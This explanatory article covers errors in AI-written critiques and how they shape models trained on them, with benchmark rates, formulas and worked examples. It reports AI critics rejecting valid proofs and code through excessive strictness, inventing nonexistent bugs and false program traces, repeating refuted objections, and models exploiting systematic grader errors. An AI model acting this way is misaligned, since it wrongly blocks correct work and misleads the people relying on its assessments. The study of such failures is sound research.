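# How wrong critiques affect models trained to critique and revise solutions

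## What does it mean to train a model on critiques, and how can a critique be wrong?

A critique is a written assessment of a solution to a problem. Developers of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use critiques in training because a critique, unlike a mark, can point to the bad step and suggest a repair. In an early example from OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models on human-written critiques of summaries, hoping the models could help people check work that is hard to check alone (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Today models often write the training critiques, and a fair number are wrong. Wang, Yue and Chen read 50 critiques that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written for their training set and found inaccuracies in about a fifth of them (*Critique Fine-Tuning*, 2025).

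### A small problem and some vocabulary

Wang and colleagues give an example that one can check in one's head. Chandra has four bowls, coloured red, blue, yellow and green, and one glass in each of the same colours. She picks a bowl and a glass. How many pairings are possible? Any bowl can go with any glass, so the answer is 4 × 4 = 16. (The problem even lists a blue bowl with a yellow glass as a possible pairing.)

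A *solution* is an answer together with its reasoning. "Each of the 4 bowls can go with any of the 4 glasses, which makes 16" is a correct solution. "Each bowl goes with the glass of its own colour, so there is 1 pairing" is wrong because the colours don't have to match, and even if they did, there would be 4 pairings. A critique consists of an *explanation*, which gives reasons, and usually a *verdict* that the solution is right or wrong. The *critic* is the model or person that writes the critique. A *reviser* is a model that reads a critique of its own answer and then keeps or changes the answer.

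### Two kinds of training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model an input and the output they want, and adjust its parameters to make each word or word fragment of that output more probable. In critique fine-tuning, the input is a question x and a solution y, and the output is the teacher's critique c. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise log P(c | x, y; θ). This objective doesn't take into account whether c is true, so the model is trained to produce the critique's false sentences as well as its true ones.

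In reinforcement learning the model writes its own outputs, and a person or program scores them. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to the same problem and compares their scores. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, gives the "advantage" of solution i as A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε), where r_i is the solution's score, mean and std are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

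Suppose a model makes four attempts at Chandra's problem, and three give the correct answer, 16, while one gives 1. Correct scoring yields 1, 1, 1, 0, with a mean of 0.75, so each correct attempt scores above the mean and the wrong one scores well below it. If the critic wrongly rejects one of the correct attempts, the scores become 0, 1, 1, 0, the mean falls to 0.5, and training pushes the rejected correct attempt down exactly as hard as the wrong one. If the critic instead approves the wrong attempt, all four scores are 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

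### What a critique does in training

A model can be trained to imitate critiques. Wang and colleagues trained models on 50,000 critiques written by GPT-4o, then tested how well the models solved problems with no critique at test time. When a critique used this way is wrong, the model learns to produce the false statement and perhaps the bad reasoning behind it.

A model can also use a critique to revise an answer. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on this task, which they call "conditional refinement": given a question, an answer and a critique, write a new answer that addresses the critique. Here an error in the critique does harm only if the model acts on it, for instance by dropping a correct answer (a *harmful flip*) or keeping a wrong one. The harm therefore depends largely on how readily models follow wrong critiques. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey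 of training with language feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained this way may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately.

A critique's last role is to supply a reward or a label. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to read a proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They then used the score as the reward for the model that writes proofs. This reward doesn't include the critic's explanation, so a false reason does no direct harm, but a wrong verdict makes the model more likely to write bad solutions or less likely to write good ones.

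In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of training on the same critiques. In the first, the model learned to predict the critique. In the second, the model answered a question, read the critique and answered again. Training then made good second answers more likely as replies to the original question alone, so that the model could later do without the critique. The second method partly protects against bad critiques, because a separate reward function scores each revised answer and the method compares that score with the average score of the first attempts. If a critique leads the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, the new answer scores below that average and training discourages it. This protection depends on how accurately the reward function scores answers.

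In *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a critic checked every solution 16 times, and a majority vote determined each step's label. A smaller model learned to reproduce the critiques that agreed with the vote, then supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. An error in the original critiques can therefore pass to the smaller model, and from there to the model trained on its rewards.

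### How a critique goes wrong

A *false alarm* is a critique that calls a correct solution wrong. Wang and colleagues report one on Chandra's problem. A model reached the answer 16 with correct reasoning. When prompted to critique that solution, the same model wrote that 4 × 4 = 16 was right but labelled the solution incorrect. The critique's objection was that the solution assumed bowls could be paired only with glasses of the same colour, which it did not.

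A *missed error* is a critique that approves a wrong solution. In the same appendix, the model wrongly answered 1, and its critique affirmed that only one valid pairing exists.

A *misleading explanation* is a critique that gives a false reason, whether or not its verdict is right. For example, a critique of the answer 1 might read, "Wrong. The bowl and the glass must have different colours, so the answer is 12." The answer 1 is wrong, but the reason given is invented. A program that records only verdicts would count this as a good critique, but a reviser who followed it would replace one wrong answer with another.

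The categories overlap. The false alarm about the 16 pairings also has a misleading explanation, since it faults the solution for an assumption that is not there. But a false alarm can also come with sound reasons. In another case from Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o restates and agrees with a solution's argument about random points on a high-dimensional sphere, remarks that it could be clearer, and concludes "wrong".

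Misleading explanations are easy to overlook, even for people who are looking for bad critiques. Wang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o misses an error in the roots of 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. The solution gives (−5 ± i√4191)/86, and the researchers rightly object, but their own correction, (−25 ± 5i√213)/86, is also wrong. Multiplying the equation through by 5 gives 43x² + 25x + 28 = 0, whose roots are (−25 ± i√4191)/86. The solution had the square root right and only the −5 wrong. The researchers accepted a slip in an earlier line and faulted the square root, so their critique has a correct verdict but a partly false explanation.

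Training can encourage this kind of error. Shao and colleagues first rewarded their critic only for matching the experts' score and using the right format. They point out that such a critic can earn full reward on a flawed proof even if the faults it reports do not exist. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models to judge 888 machine-written proofs that experts had annotated. When the grading required a sound explanation as well as the right verdict, the models' average accuracy on flawed proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. Some of the explanations that failed were incomplete rather than false, so the drop is an upper estimate of how often explanations were misleading. Accuracy on valid proofs hardly changed, presumably because approving a proof requires less explanation.

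### The two error rates

Two rates measure how often the critic's verdicts are wrong. The rate *a* is the share of correct solutions that the critic marks as wrong, and *b* is the share of wrong solutions that it marks as correct.

| | Critic approves | Critic condemns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution ("16") | right verdict | false alarm, rate a |
| Wrong solution ("1") | missed error, rate b | right verdict |

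A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a model rejects valid proofs (a) or accepts flawed ones (b). On the proofs of Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had a = 21.1% and b = 26.7%, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a = 3.6% and b = 62.1%. Neither rate counts correct verdicts with misleading explanations, which have to be measured separately.

A critic's false alarms can also be measured as a share of the correct solutions or as a share of its condemnations, and the two figures can be very different. Suppose a critic condemns 10% of correct solutions (a) and accepts 30% of wrong ones (b). Given 1,000 solutions of which half are correct, it condemns 50 correct solutions and 350 wrong ones, so one condemnation in eight is a false alarm. If 900 of the 1,000 are correct, the same critic condemns 90 correct solutions and 70 wrong ones, so more than half of its condemnations are false alarms.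 A critic's condemnations therefore become less reliable as the model writing the solutions improves, if its error rates stay the same.

Both rates also depend on what counts as correct. Someone might reach 16 by adding four bowls to four glasses and doubling the result for no reason. A critique that calls this solution wrong is right about the reasoning, but if the experiment's answer key contains only the number 16, the experimenters will record a false alarm. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about rewards, noting that before anyone measures an error, the designer chooses whether a lucky answer deserves one.

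### The trouble with "false positive"

Many papers report these errors as "false positives" and "false negatives", but researchers disagree about which outcome is the positive one. Some treat the critic as looking for faults, so a positive is a fault found and a false positive is a false alarm. Rahman and colleagues use the term this way in the prompt that has their critic review its own work. Others treat the critic as certifying solutions, so a positive is an approval and a false positive is a missed error. Kong and colleagues, Shao and colleagues, and Gupta and Joshi follow this second convention, as does *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which defines a critic's false positives as endorsements of a wrong answer and its false negatives as fabricated objections to a correct one.

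Wang and colleagues use both conventions in one appendix. They call correct solutions that the model flags as wrong "false positives" in their analysis of why models fail to check themselves, and "False Negatives" in the list of observed problems a little further on.

Other papers use "false positive" differently. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), it means a solution that reaches the right final answer by unsound reasoning. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses it for false alarms, but calculates the "false-positive rate" with a different denominator. It takes all the flags a reviewer raised on clean copies of papers and reports the share that a panel judged clearly false. This rate can rise even when the number of false alarms falls. When GPT-5.5 reviewed machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt cut its clearly false flags from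 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the rate rose from about 9% to 13%.

The terms "false alarm" and "missed error" avoid this difficulty because each describes the mistake directly. Readers comparing figures from the original papers will need to check which convention each figure uses.

### Random and systematic errors

Two critics with the same a and b can have very different effects on a model, depending on whether their errors are random or systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for critics that supply rewards. An error is *random* if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the solution is correct. It is *systematic* if that chance also depends on some other feature of the problem or solution, such as a keyword, a format, or an answer close to the true one.

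Suppose a critic errs at random on Chandra's problem, with a and b both at 10%. Solutions that give 16 earn an average reward of 0.9, and solutions that give 1 earn 0.1. The reward is noisy but still favours the correct answer, and the model cannot provoke the errors. Now suppose a critic approves any solution that mentions matching colours. A solution that argues from matching colours to the answer 1 earns full reward every time, the same as a correct solution. Such solutions may be rare at first, so b may start small, but the model can produce more of them, and b rises as it does. We therefore learn little about this critic from an error rate measured before training.

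When critiques are used as rewards, systematic false alarms tend to be less dangerous than systematic missed errors. If a critic marks every solution that contains a multiplication sign as wrong, the model can learn to avoid the false alarms by writing "four times four" instead. Egashira and colleagues found in experiments on arithmetic that random errors at moderate rates and systematic false alarms mostly delayed learning, while systematic missed errors could halt progress early or destroy the model's ability altogether.

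Their experiments cover only rewards, but the distinction plausibly matters in the other roles too. A model that imitates critiques has no pattern to learn from random errors, but if a mistake recurs in the same circumstances, the model can learn it like anything else in the text. A majority vote over 16 critiques, as in the work of Rahman and colleagues, will usually override an occasional random error. But if the critic misreads Chandra's problem the same way each time, all 16 votes will be for the answer 1.

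## How often do critics condemn correct solutions, and why?

Published false-alarm rates for recent critics range from about 1% to 59%. The rate depends on the model, the subject, the instructions and how strictly the researchers define "correct".

### The fifty-critique audit

Wang and colleagues found inaccuracies in about 20% of the GPT-4o critiques they audited. These critiques misjudged correct steps, missed errors or explained things imprecisely, but the researchers don't say how many did each, so the audit doesn't give a false-alarm rate. The sample was also small, at 50 critiques. If it was random and ten were faulty, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, or about 5,500 to 16,500 faulty critiques in the full training set of 50,000.

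Wang and colleagues also say that over 50% of the solutions in their source data were wrong, but GPT-4o condemned only about 44%. If both figures are right, GPT-4o approved more wrong solutions than it condemned correct ones.

The false alarm that Wang and colleagues publish concerns random points on a sphere. In a space of many dimensions, two random points on a sphere almost always lie at nearly right angles to each other, as measured from the centre. The problem is to find the flaw in an attempted refutation, in which an arc of random length is laid on the sphere in a random direction and its two ends are often nowhere near a right angle apart. The solution correctly answers that the original claim is about points chosen independently and uniformly, and the arc method chooses them differently. GPT-4o's critique included the same point and a request for more clarity, but its verdict was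 still "wrong". Wang and colleagues call this overly harsh. The prompt may have contributed, since it allowed only "right" or "wrong" and gave no guidance on how to judge a correct answer that could be clearer.

In the second published case, GPT-4o approved wrong roots for the polynomial 43x²/5 + 5x + 28/5. The solution had miscalculated 4ac, the product in the quadratic formula, as 238, when the true value is 4 × 43/5 × 28/5 = 192.64. GPT-4o repeated the 238, as the researchers did in their own faulty correction, and so got √213, while the solution's final line had √4191. To match that line, GPT-4o multiplied √213 by √19.67, a factor based only on the answer it was supposed to be checking.

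One critique that the paper presents as a good example is also doubtful. A solution about cell division in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) says that mitosis helps to produce eggs and sperm. GPT-4o marks the whole answer wrong because eggs and sperm come from meiosis, a different process. This is true of animals, but plants are also eukaryotes, and their eggs and sperm form by mitosis. Human auditors can overlook a critic's mistakes, so the 20% may be an undercount.

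*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of critiques from an earlier benchmark. The verdict was right in 81.3% of the critiques, but 26.0% of all critiques had a right verdict and were still rated low quality. An audit that compared only verdicts would have missed these low-quality critiques. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

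### Rates on correct and flawed solutions

The most detailed figures for current models come from Kong and colleagues' 888 machine-written proofs. The table gives the share of valid proofs each model rejected and the share of flawed proofs it accepted.

| Critic | False alarms (a) | Missed errors (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 61.3% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 4.8% | 61.3% |
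| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.5% | 44.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 19.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% |

The four models with the fewest false alarms each accepted more than half of the flawed proofs, so their low rates come largely from approving proofs too readily. But differences in strictness don't explain all the variation, because GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.5 on both correct and flawed proofs.

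On a subset of 91 proofs at the level of doctoral exams, the models that wrote better proofs were better at rejecting flawed ones, but also tended to reject more valid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, which wrote the best proofs, rejected about 47% of the valid proofs in this subset.

These rates are probably higher than the same models would show on ordinary proofs. Kong and colleagues had a model check each candidate proof several times and kept those on which its verdicts differed, so the collection consists of proofs that are hard to judge. However, a proof counted as valid only if the experts marked no errors, not even repairable ones, so none of the critics' false alarms were about proofs with known minor errors.

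Models that review hardware code show the opposite tendency. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarises Mahmud's RTLReview-Bench, in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. Simulation had confirmed which modules worked, so differences of opinion about style can't explain the rejections.

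Gupta and Joshi collect more examples of both tendencies among models that check answers for reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model that outputs a score, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Researchers created the wrong answers in the AceMath test by corrupting correct ones, which may have made them easier to spot.

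*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports much lower rates. In this study, a strong model proposes a solution, a second copy of it acts as critic and states whether it agrees, and a weaker model gives the final verdict. The paper gives each outcome as a share of all debates, so the critics' false-alarm rates here are recalculated as shares of correct solutions. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the rates were 1.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (one false alarm) and 2.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 (two). On competitive programming problems, they were 4.4% for gpt-oss-120B, 4.7% for Qwen3.5-122B and 16.4% for the smaller Qwen3.5-35B.

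The instructions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* probably helped keep these numbers low. For the programming problems, they told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution and warned that it would lose if it disagreed with one the judge found correct. Few critics in other studies are given such a rule.

The critics' false alarms also did little harm to the judge's final verdicts. The researchers compared debates with "consultancy", in which the proposer argues for its solution and no critic replies. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic made the judge more accurate, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. Wrongful rejections didn't increase in any of the five. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion without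 checking it. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, a review of its correct verdicts found that it had checked independently in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

False alarms can also be concentrated on certain tasks, which an average rate does not show. *VerifierBench* (2026) studies programs that models write to check whether an AI agent has completed a task. Some of these programs reject every attempt at their task, whether or not it is correct, and they account for 88% to 96% of all wrongful rejections. These errors are worse for training than the same number of wrongful rejections scattered at random, because no correct attempt at the affected tasks ever passes.

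### Excessive strictness

Strong critics of proofs raise false alarms mainly because they apply a stricter standard of rigour than mathematicians do. Kong and colleagues classified 95 of GPT-5.5's rejections of valid proofs and attributed 94 to excessive strictness. GPT-5.5 treated customary omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as errors. In one example, it rejected a sound argument about stability because the argument used a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation.

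The benchmark's rules explain some of these rejections. Critics were prompted to "judge conservatively" when a step was plausible but under-justified, and a proof counted as condemned if the critique listed even one substantive issue. A critic that considered a proof essentially sound but mentioned a gap could therefore be recorded as rejecting it. However, the human experts had similar instructions about unsupported claims, and they passed these proofs.

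Critics raise similar false alarms in research mathematics and economics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested critics on 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs. The baseline critics, including GPT-5.4, rejected several valid proofs over nonexistent logical gaps or unstated standard conventions. They did so again when the researchers resampled the critics' responses, so a majority vote would not have removed these false alarms. A more elaborate system, which had to confirm a flaw before reporting it, passed 8 of the 11 valid proofs and stalled on the other three over conventions that the researchers considered ambiguous. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist who used OpenAI's Codex to attack draft theorems describes false alarms over mismatched conventions and demands for needless generality, but gives no count.

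A critic can apply such a standard through every revision. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises a proof and another criticises it. They entered it in FirstProof, a contest of ten research problems whose solutions were not public. On the third problem, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, but the contest's referees then judged it correct apart from minor revisions. The system clears the critic's memory every three rounds, so objections left over from early drafts probably don't fully explain the rejections.

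Whether this was a false alarm depends on the standard. The critic had to decide whether the proof was complete and correct, while the referees could accept it and still ask for small changes. A critic that rejects a proof over a small but real defect is wrong by the referees' standard, even though its explanation is useful. This was also only one of six cases in which the referees accepted the system's work, and on most problems the critic helped keep wrong proofs from being accepted.

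### Instructions and training that favour rejection

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked models whether programs met their written requirements and found that the models often rejected correct code. More detailed prompts made this worse, particularly those that required an explanation and a proposed correction. One plausible reason is that asking for a correction implies that the code has a fault, so the model finds something to correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* points out that these models were from an earlier generation. Newer models that reason at length before answering are generally better at judging code.

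The debate study tests this more directly, but in judges rather than critics. Its original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work and to trace the program independently. In the transcripts, the researchers found judges reporting nonexistent bugs in programs that both the proposer and the critic had rightly called correct. In one case, the judge wrote that a line of Python would overwrite the last element of a list whenever an index was −1, although the line directly above ruled out that case. The judge then "traced" the program twice and got two different outputs, both wrong.

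The researchers deleted the sceptical passages from the prompt and ran the judge again. When Qwen3.5-35B judged solutions that only the proposer had defended, its macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, rose from 0.692 to 0.774. They attribute the gain to removing text that pushed the judge towards overruling correct proposers. The deleted text had also told the judge to demand a concrete failing input before condemning a program and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt, but these safeguards evidently hadn't been enough.

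The change barely affected the larger Qwen3.5-122B, and gpt-oss-20B got worse, partly because it produced more verdicts in a format that the software couldn't read. Removing sceptical wording therefore doesn't help every model, and developers need to test a critic's prompt on the model that will use it.

Training can also make a critic more likely to reject correct solutions. Kong and colleagues trained a critic from Intern-S2-Preview-35B and tested each version on 94 proofs kept out of training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts lowered missed errors from 48.4% to 32.7% but raised false alarms from 23.9% to 34.5%. For a later version, the team also rewarded sound explanations and added more expert-annotated proofs. Most of these proofs were flawed, because the team had picked them for being error-prone, and false alarms reached 43.2%. The team then added about 1,200 valid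 proofs, made by repairing flawed ones, and the rate fell to 18.6%. With only 94 test proofs the exact figures are uncertain, but a drop of nearly 25 points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that a critic trained mostly on flawed proofs learns to expect flaws.

### Misreadings, false traces and framings

Some critics apply a reasonable standard but misread the solution. In the false alarm about Chandra's 16 pairings, for example, the critic objected to an assumption that wasn't in the solution.

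The debate study describes two such failures. In an ARC puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6, acting as critic, worked out the right rule and derived a row of the answer grid that matched the proposer's. But when it checked the proposer's grid, it misread a 6 as a 7 and condemned the answer for using an illegal colour. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its objection. In a programming problem called "The Tournament", Qwen3.5-122B simulated a correct program by hand but left out a line that lowers a counter at the end of each round. Its trace ended in −1, but the program prints 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, and the critic responded with the same trace.

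False traces of this sort appeared in 65% to 85% of the false alarms reviewed on programming problems, but in almost none of those on the ARC puzzles. The researchers think this is because a made-up rule has to fit several worked examples, whereas a made-up trace looks convincing to anyone who doesn't run the program. The percentages are rough because Claude Opus labelled the transcripts and no human checked its labels.

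The same review found that judges who rejected correct solutions were seldom careless and had typically built an elaborate argument on a mistaken rule or trace. The length and detail of a critique are therefore poor evidence that its objection is valid. Judges who approved wrong solutions had often done too little work, for instance by restating the proposer's claims instead of checking them.

A wrong framing can lead a critic to condemn a correct solution or approve a wrong one, depending on where the framing comes from. A critic that adopts the solution's framing tends to miss errors. In the debate study, critics who approved wrong solutions had accepted the proposer's rule or reading of the problem in 85% to 100% of the reviewed cases. ProofCouncil had the same weakness. Of the 21 answers that mathematicians reviewed, two solved easier problems than the ones posed, and Schmitt and colleagues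 note that a critic who shares the author's reading is unlikely to catch this.

Critics sometimes reject a correct solution because its framing differs from their own. Of 17 valid proofs that Intern-S2-Preview-35B rejected, Kong and colleagues attribute five rejections to this cause. In their example, the critic rejects a proof because it builds the Borel sets, a standard family of sets, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both produce the same family.

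### How many condemnations are right?

How many of a critic's condemnations are right depends, as noted earlier, on how many of the solutions are wrong. Let w be the share of solutions that are wrong. The critic rightly condemns a share w(1 − b) of all solutions and wrongly condemns a share (1 − w)a. The fraction of its condemnations that are right is therefore

w(1 − b) / [w(1 − b) + (1 − w)a].

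Suppose a critic condemns 80% of wrong solutions and 10% of correct ones. If half of the solutions are wrong, 89% of its condemnations are right. If only 5% are wrong, it rightly condemns 4% of all solutions and wrongly condemns 9.5%, so 4/13.5, or 30%, of its condemnations are right. If fewer than one in nine solutions are wrong, most of its condemnations are false alarms.

Restoring high reliability requires a very low false-alarm rate. If 5% of solutions are wrong and the critic still catches 80% of them, it can condemn no more than about one in 200 correct solutions for 90% of its condemnations to be right. None of the critics in the table above comes close to that rate, though they faced unusually difficult proofs.

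The debate study shows the effect when a moderate share of solutions are wrong. Qwen3.5-35B got about 35% of its programming problems wrong. As a critic, it objected to 16.4% of correct programs, and these false alarms made up about a third of its objections. Qwen3.5-122B got 26% wrong and objected to 4.7% of correct programs, and false alarms made up about 15% of its objections.

If 5% of the proofs in a collection were flawed and the models made errors at the same rates as on Kong and colleagues' proofs, about 84% of GPT-5.5's condemnations would be false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 rejects few valid proofs, but it also catches few flawed ones, so about 64% of its condemnations would still be false alarms.

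The calculation matters to anyone who assembles critiques for training. More than half of the solutions Wang and colleagues used were wrong, so even a fairly strict critic would be right most of the times it condemned one. If a developer applied the same recipe and critic to a much stronger model's solutions, with one in twenty wrong, most of the condemnations could be false.

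## What happens to a model that learns from partly wrong critiques?

A model that imitates critiques can learn its teacher's mistakes, especially those that recur in the same circumstances. Random errors in verdicts do less harm, because the model can average them out and may then judge solutions more reliably than its teacher.

### Why imitation preserves errors

Critique fine-tuning maximises log P(c | x, y; θ), the log-probability of the teacher's critique c given question x and solution y. A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so this quantity is a sum over the tokens of the critique:

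log P(c | x, y; θ) = Σₜ log P(cₜ | x, y, c₁, …, cₜ₋₁; θ).

Training gives tokens in false sentences the same weight as tokens in true ones. The solution being critiqued appears only as input, so training doesn't push the model to write solutions like it, even when it is bad.

When an ideal student cannot tell a group of solutions apart, it labels them wrong exactly as often as its teacher does. Suppose the teacher labels a share r of the group wrong, and the student gives the verdict "wrong" a probability s. The student's average log-probability for the teacher's verdicts is r log s + (1 − r) log(1 − s), which is highest when s = r. The same holds for explanations, so if a fifth of the teacher's critiques on some topic contain a particular false claim, a fifth of the ideal student's critiques on that topic will contain it too.

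The order of the critique also matters. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to explain first and end with "right" or "wrong", so their student model learns to give its verdict last. If the student writes a false objection, it will then probably conclude "wrong", even if it would have approved the same solution on another attempt.

The student model learns correct insights from critiques in the same way it learns errors. Training on a critique that reworks a calculation or names the correct rule makes the student more likely to produce that calculation or rule, including when it solves problems itself, because it uses the same parameters for both tasks.

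### How unequal error rates shift the verdict

Let p be the chance that a solution is wrong, given everything the student can tell about it. The teacher condemns a wrong solution with probability 1 − b and a correct one with probability a. The share of such solutions that the teacher condemns is therefore

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p,

and this is the probability that an ideal student learns to give the verdict "wrong". *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves the same formula for any two-way classification with random label errors.

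"Wrong" becomes the more probable verdict when this expression exceeds one half, which happens when

p > (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b).

If the teacher condemns 20% of correct solutions (a = 0.2) and passes 5% of wrong ones (b = 0.05), the threshold is 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. Among 100 solutions that each have a 40% chance of being wrong, about 40 are wrong and 60 are correct. The teacher condemns about 38 of the wrong ones and 12 of the correct ones, which is half of the 100. The student will therefore condemn a solution that is slightly more than 40% likely to be wrong, even though it is probably correct.

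Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this threshold for classifiers in general in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). It moves away from 0.5 only when one kind of error is more common than the other. If a and b are both 20%, it stays at 0.5, and *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that the same holds for any equal rates below one half.

Even when the two kinds of error are equally common, the student needs more examples than it would without them. The teacher rejects certainly wrong solutions more often than certainly correct ones, and the difference between the two frequencies is 1 − a − b. As this difference shrinks, the student needs more examples to distinguish it from chance variation. Chance variation falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the number needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − a − b)².

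The table applies both formulas to some invented teachers and to three of the critics that Kong and colleagues tested on hard proofs.

| Teacher | a | b | Student condemns when p exceeds | Examples needed, relative to a perfect teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2.8 times |
| Mostly false alarms | 20% | 5% | 40% | 1.8 times |
| Mostly missed errors | 5% | 20% | 60% | 1.8 times |
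| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55% | 3.7 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1% | 35.0% | 53% | 9.8 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | never | 8.5 times |

GPT-5.2 made many errors of both kinds. Their effects on the threshold nearly cancel, but a student would need about ten times as many examples. Claude Opus 4.8 approved most of the flawed proofs, so a student trained on its verdicts on such proofs would assign approval a higher probability than rejection, even for a proof it had correctly identified as flawed. The opposite happens when a exceeds one half. One critic of hardware code in the previous section rejected 59% of correct modules, so its student would tend to reject every module, including those it had correctly identified as correct.

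A moderate shift in the threshold changes fewer verdicts than the teacher's error rates might suggest. With a threshold of 0.4, an ideal student departs from the best possible verdict only on solutions with p between 0.4 and 0.5. It approves every solution it recognises as correct, while its teacher marks a fifth of them as wrong. A capable student would lose little accuracy, because it can clearly classify most solutions as right or wrong.

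The calculation also makes a problem from the end of the previous section less worrying: most condemnations in a training set may be false if most of the solutions are correct. Suppose again that 5% of solutions are wrong, a is 10% and b is 20%. About 70% of the teacher's condemnations are then false, but the student condemns only solutions that are more than 57% likely to be wrong.

### What the calculation assumes

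The student must have enough examples and capacity to learn the teacher's frequencies accurately, and developers must take the student's more probable verdict. If they sample a single critique instead, there is no threshold, and the student, like its teacher, has probability a of condemning a solution it can recognize as correct. Because the explanation comes before the verdict, it can be hard to tell from one critique which verdict is more probable, but developers can estimate this by sampling many critiques and taking the majority verdict.

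If these assumptions hold and the developers know a and b, they can undo the shift. A solution with p = 0.5 gets the verdict "wrong" with probability (1 + a − b)/2, or 57.5% in the example, so they can judge a solution wrong only when at least that share of its sampled critiques have that verdict. Natarajan and colleagues show that weighting the training labels has the same effect. In the example, "wrong" labels would get a weight of 0.425 and "correct" labels 0.575, because the teacher's "wrong" verdicts are less reliable than its "correct" ones. With such corrections, their classifiers reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset in which 40% of the labels were corrupted.

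Choosing a new cut-off can correct the student's verdicts because random errors don't change the order in which it ranks solutions from most to least suspect. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) explains that the only difficulty is finding the right cut-off. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a small neural network trained on mislabelled data also needed only a new cut-off. However, this doesn't remove false claims from the explanations the student has learned to write.

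The most doubtful assumption is that the teacher's errors are random.

### When the errors follow a pattern

If the teacher's error rates vary with some feature of the solution, the formula still holds, with separate values of a and b for each kind of solution. Suppose a teacher condemns 10% of correct solutions overall. If these false alarms are random and b is also 10%, an ideal student approves every solution that it can identify as correct. Now suppose the false alarms are instead exactly the correct solutions that skip a routine step. For these solutions a is 100%, so a student that can detect a skipped step will condemn them all. More training data would remove the effect of the random errors, but it would make the student more confident in condemning correct solutions that skip a step.

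A wrong rule learned from critiques can also cause false alarms more often after training than it did in the training data. For example, a student may learn from a teacher with a measured false-alarm rate of 10% to reject any proof that skips a routine step. If it then judges proofs by experts, who may skip such a step in 60% of their correct proofs, its false-alarm rate will be 60%.

The false alarms of strong critics look more like this second case. In Kong and colleagues' work, nearly all of GPT-5.5's rejections of valid proofs came from an overly strict standard of rigour, which a student could learn from the text. A student could also learn a factual misconception. For example, GPT-4o's claim that eggs and sperm never come from mitosis, which is false for plants, will probably recur whenever the topic comes up.

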